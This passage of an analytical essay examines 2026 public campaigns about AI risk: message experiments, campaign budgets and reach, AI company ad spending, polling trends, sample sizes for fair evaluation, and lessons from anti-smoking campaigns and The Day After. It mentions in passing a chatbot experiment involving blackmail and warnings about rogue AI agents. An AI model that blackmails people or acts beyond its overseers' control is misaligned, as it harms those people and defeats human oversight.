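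The warning about jobs increased demand for intervention, but it did not significantly change the share of participants who said they would sign a petition. Participants could choose one of three real petitions on Change.org, and 45% of the control group said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that share by about three points. These results count somewhat against the idea that jobs are the best theme for mobilizing people, though a politician's statement about the economy may be duller than the messages Trippenbach and colleagues tested.

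Across all the groups, about 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% of the sample signed on the website. The link came at the end of a long survey, when many people probably wanted to finish. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment shows how messages affected intentions but not how they affected signing.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behavior in other research. Chatbots that tried to persuade people to act raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points in experiments, but there was no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most.

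About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in their support for any specific policy. Only about a quarter of the original sample took part, so the survey could easily have missed an effect half the size of the original one. But the effect of reading one statement in a survey was likely to fade, especially in months that included a US presidential election and the fall of the German government.

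The follow-up survey also asked participants which petitions they thought other people would sign, a question that comes close to measuring a descriptive norm. Participants, even those who had chosen the optimistic petition, expected the pessimistic and balanced petitions to attract far more signatures than the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues think this expectation may explain why the optimistic statement did not make optimists more willing to sign the petition that matched their views.

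If they are right, what people expect of others already influences how they act on AI. But these answers describe a perception people held two months after reading the statements, and they don't show that a message created it. Respondents also weren't asked whether friends or family would approve of signing.

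## AI risk campaigns in the field and how they differ from earlier ones

In 2026, organizations worried about AI began paying to reach the public on a large scale. They mostly want people to support rules for companies, unlike anti-smoking campaigners who try to persuade teenagers to refuse cigarettes.

### The campaigns of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched "Protect What's Human" in February. The campaign could spend up to $8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). It started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state. About 30 million people live in those states, so even the whole budget would come to about 25 cents per resident.

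The announcement doesn't mention extinction. The advertisements praise the hands that built America and say that a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, spoke for the campaign. These themes resemble the ones about jobs and children that did best in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

Other groups pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. In Berkeley, the eight-week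 Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society.

View counts measure only a video's reach. One YouTuber's video about a chatbot experiment did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder". It then reached 10 million views. Paid creators may also disagree with the message. Hank Green of SciShow told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us.

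Some of the work is aimed at parents and children. In March, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The form could give evaluators a rare measure of behavior, but a rise in reports might reflect either more harm or more parents knowing about the form. The parents' group Parents RISE! and the American Federation of Teachers signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) is collecting public signatures for the declaration.

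The organizers have said much more about money and reach than about results. Hardin's announcement includes no plan to measure whether the campaign changes opinions, and the latest press releases and statements in the Future of Life Institute's *Media room* include no evaluation. ControlAI gave the Inquirer view counts as its results. After the midterm elections in November, the institute issued a statement titled "The pro-human movement is winning", but an election result can't show what effect an advertisement had. Evaluations may still come, since the first cohort study of The Real Cost appeared three years after that campaign's launch.

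### The companies' own advertising

AI companies spend far more. Marketing Brew (2026) published estimates of their spending on ordinary scheduled television from the measurement company iSpot.

| Company | All of 2025 | January 1 to April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $190.5 million | $81.7 million |
| OpenAI | $65.5 million | $64.9 million |
| Meta | $65.7 million | $64.2 million |
| Microsoft | $61.1 million | $34.4 million |
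| Anthropic | $16.5 million | $21.1 million |
| Total | $399.3 million | $266.3 million |

The total probably overstates spending on AI, because only Google's figure is explicitly for AI products. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except AI products, and together they spent $86 million in 16 weeks, more than ten times the maximum budget of "Protect What's Human". The campaign's maximum budget would buy about one 30-second slot during the 2026 Super Bowl.

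Most of this advertising sells products and doesn't argue about risk, but it can still affect norms. Google's Super Bowl advertisement presents AI as something ordinary families use by showing a mother and son picturing their new home with its chatbot. The Real Cost didn't have to compete with cigarette advertisements on television, where US law has banned them since 1971. If AI companies also start running safety advertisements, evaluators should check whether they backfire, as Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" may have done.

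The industry also pays for political advertising through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z wanted to block state AI rules. Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having fought "MAGA", President Trump's movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Advertisements like these can influence who writes AI rules even if they don't change public opinion about AI.

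The spending hasn't made the industry popular. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that technology executives also paid for advertisements in favor of data centers. But large majorities of voters in November opposed building one in their community, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). These figures don't show that the advertising had no effect, because opposition might have been even greater without it.

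### Concern and support for regulation

Most Americans already support regulating AI. In a poll published in September, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a poll of 2,140 adults the same month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

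Survey answers about extinction depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of voters in an early summer poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) give figures for several years or months.

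| Share of Americans who | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (2022), 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Are more concerned than excited, ages 18 to 29 | 39% (2024), 47% (2025) | 55% (June 2026) |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
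| Put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026) | 21% (October 2026) |

(The first three rows come from McClain and Park, the last two from Navigator Research.)

None of these polls asked what people think their friends or neighbors believe about AI, so they measure personal attitudes rather than norms.

### Why the campaigns can't claim the credit

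The largest rise in general concern came between 2022 and 2023, long before the 2026 campaigns, so ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more likely cause. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, but half of the increase since 2024 had happened by 2025.

Fear of extinction hasn't risen steadily either. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs reports the share was 36% in late 2024, and a later YouGov poll found it had begun to rise again after March 2025. The share can evidently move by ten percentage points without a large campaign.

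The share of people who call AI a priority rose during the campaigns, but the timing suggests other causes. The share grew by four points in the eight months to August 2026, which include the first six months of "Protect What's Human", and then by ten points in about two months. During those two months, there were warnings about rogue AI agents, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Data centers had also become an issue in major election races, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

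The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities also rose, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Most or all of that increase had happened by the time "Protect What's Human" was seven weeks old. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry about AI rose in Britain too, although the institute's campaign ran only in American states.

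Party politics may also explain some of the change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% and 44%). A Republican president who opposed slowing AI down could produce this pattern without any advertising.

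The campaigns may still have contributed. An advertisement about losing control of AI may persuade more people after a real incident, and campaigners may have helped reporters notice the incidents. National polls can't separate these effects. Comparing the five campaign states with others would remove the influence of national events, but several of them were considering AI laws when the institute chose them, and a debate in the state legislature could change opinions there even without advertising.

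### How large a fair test would have to be

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to see a campaign or not, then poll both groups on a question that about half of people answer yes to. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ d² ≈ 3.92 ÷ d²

where d is the true difference between the groups, written as a fraction (0.01 for one percentage point). The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

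| True effect of the campaign | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 6.3 points | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.55 points | 130,000 |

An ordinary poll of 1,000 people in each group can therefore reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. The last row is the average effect in the 819 Facebook experiments on vaccine advertising. Almost no poll that a newspaper or charity commissions could detect a campaign effect that small.

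Two changes would reduce the number of people the test needs. Researchers could interview the same people before and after the campaign, which would cut the number by about half if the first answers strongly predicted the second (a correlation of 0.7). They could also track an opinion that fewer people hold. If 10% of people call AI a top priority, detecting a one-point rise takes about 14,000 people in each group. Asking about priority also makes sense when most of a campaign's audience already agrees with it.

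Running a campaign across whole states makes its effect much harder to detect, because people in one state share the same local news and politicians, and their opinions tend to move together. Suppose that, without a campaign, state opinion would drift from the national trend with a standard deviation of about two points. With five campaign states and five comparison states, researchers could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 3.5 points, even if they interviewed every resident. To detect a one-point effect, they would need about 63 states in each group.

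Television markets, which the FDA randomized for its smokeless tobacco campaign, would be a better choice because there are 210 of them. A group with $8 million could randomly choose which markets see its advertisements first and survey the others before the advertisements run there. At an assumed $5 per online interview, 78,000 interviews would cost about $390,000, or 5% of the budget. If the campaign could afford only a few markets, it could at least rule out a large effect.

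### How AI differs from smoking and drunk driving

Even a well-evaluated AI campaign would have a different task from the earlier ones.

| | Smoking | Drunk driving | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the risk | Mostly the smoker | Mostly the driver | For catastrophic risks, mostly developers and governments |
| Act to avoid | Smoking a cigarette | Driving after drinking | No single act |
| Visible harm | Illness, often decades later | Crashes, within minutes | Some harm now, but no catastrophe yet |
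| Expert agreement | Nearly complete | Nearly complete | Divided over extinction |
| How common the behavior is | 18% of US students in a month (2002) | Up to a tenth of US drivers in a month | Two thirds of US adults in a month |
| Help from law and price | Taxes, smoke-free laws | Legal limits, breath tests | Rules for developers |

The most important difference is that people have much less control over AI risk through their own behavior. A teenager who never smokes avoids most of the danger from cigarettes, but someone who never uses a chatbot is as exposed to an AI catastrophe as everyone else. Each driver who stays sober also makes the roads a little safer for strangers, while one person giving up chatbots has no comparable effect.

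AI risk campaigns also have no single act to discourage, which makes a norm harder to create. Friends can object when someone picks up the car keys after four beers, but they can't tell whether someone is worried enough about AI, and there is no obvious moment to speak up.

AI use is also much more common than the behaviors earlier campaigns targeted. In early 2026, 67% of Americans had used AI at least a few times in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. The Montana campaign could truthfully say that most young adults didn't drink and drive. A similar message about AI would undermine an abstinence campaign, because it would have to say that most people use AI.

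Doctors agree that smoking kills, so a teenager who checks an anti-smoking advertisement will find it is right. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That does not rule out a serious danger later, and company leaders' calls for a slowdown have since made the warnings harder to dismiss. But someone who checks a warning that AI will kill everyone will still find credible people who disagree. A campaign can avoid much of this problem by supporting safety standards, which people can want without being sure of the danger.

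Current harms, such as fraud or damage to a child's mental health, are easier to show than a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own.

Raising prices is unlikely to do much to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. A cigarette tax makes smoking less attractive to teenagers, but a tax on chatbot subscriptions wouldn't make a company test its next model more carefully. Laws can apply to companies directly and may also strengthen norms, as smoke-free laws probably did.

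### Norms for users, developers and voters

A campaign aimed at users would have to target specific behaviors, such as giving a young child an AI companion or sending a friend's private messages to a chatbot. These resemble the behaviors that earlier campaigns tried to change, so the lessons of those campaigns apply most directly here. Researchers could measure norms around companion apps by asking parents how many families in their child's class allow them and whether other parents would disapprove. A norm against giving children these apps could protect them without making a catastrophe less likely.

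The norms that matter most for catastrophic risk are those among developers. A company might want to spend three more months testing a model, but only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Bicchieri calls this a conditional preference. A company with this preference will hurry if it expects its rivals to hurry. An enforceable rule or a verified agreement could give each company a reason to expect the others to comply, which advertisements in Iowa can't do.

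Most people already support the policies that campaigners want, but few act on that support or rank the issue highly, so a campaign has more room to raise AI's priority than to win agreement. Support for a policy is a personal attitude, whereas the related norm would be an expectation among voters or legislators that politicians who ignore AI safety will face criticism. A campaign could publicize that most Americans want independent safety standards, but this would correct a false belief only if people underestimate that support, which researchers need to check first.

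### "The Day After"

Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a danger that people can't avoid through their own conduct. On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). Nuclear freeze activists, who wanted to halt the buildup of nuclear weapons, organized viewing parties because they thought the film would win people over, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would.

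Both sides overestimated the film's influence. *Before and after the day after* used random national telephone surveys, conducted before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast, and also examined communications to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform views on nuclear weapons or start a new movement. It helped President Reagan, whose nuclear policy the activists opposed, because some viewers rallied behind the country's leader. A frightening AI campaign might similarly help a politician who promises to protect the country by beating China.

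One evening is too short to detect slower changes, and support for a freeze was already too high to rise much. Overpeck notes that up to eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in 1982, and hundreds of thousands had marched in New York that June. He agrees that the film did little to change opinion about a freeze, but argues that it drew many people into the debate. Both accounts can be true because thousands of people can write letters or attend meetings without noticeably changing the results of a national survey.

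Another before-and-after survey found that people became less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war and less confident that they could do anything about it, but more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, probably because of the controversy around the film. Comparing people who saw an AI campaign with people who didn't could mislead for a similar reason, because news coverage can reach both groups.

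Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, but most didn't write to politicians, join organizations or sign petitions. In one local survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about a third on average. Fiske attributes the inaction to people paying little attention to politics and having no reason to think their actions would matter. The voters in Jain's poll who expect extinction but don't rank AI among their main issues may also see no reason to think their actions would matter.

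The film may have had its greatest effect on Reagan, who watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film and other events that fall led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy on nuclear weapons. But the other events were serious. In September, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and in November, its military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a real attack. This makes the film's effect hard to isolate, just as it is hard to isolate an AI campaign's effect on the polls of October 2026.

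### Spending on the public or on rules

Supporters of mass campaigns can point out that AI safety donors have already tried focusing on elites instead. The Inquirer reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This put sympathetic people into AI companies, universities and government, but one group's research still found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Experts inside an institution can draft a law, but elected politicians have to vote for it, often against the wishes of an industry that spends heavily on elections. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the newspaper that many people in AI safety risk being too close to AI companies to propose solutions that would hurt those companies.

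Advertising about AI risk could be worthwhile even if it changes few opinions. Like news coverage of drunk driving, an AI campaign could work mainly by leading to new laws. If a few thousand people in the right districts call their representatives about a bill, they might affect the vote even if national polls don't change.

One argument against funding a campaign is that most people already want regulation, so persuading more of them adds little. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effect of one statement about AI and jobs disappeared within two months, so a campaign may have to keep spending to hold people's attention. A small number of companies and officials control the most dangerous decisions, and $8 million would pay for many researchers, lawyers and model testers. A law also stays in force after the advertising money runs out, unless a legislature repeals it.

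Publicity could also make a bipartisan cause partisan. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that funding for opposing camps has polarized the field and undermined policy. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction risk is a reason to take this concern seriously, although nobody has shown that campaigns caused the gap. Conservative support matters most in states where Republicans control the legislature, so a campaign there should track opinion by party and change its message if only Democrats respond.
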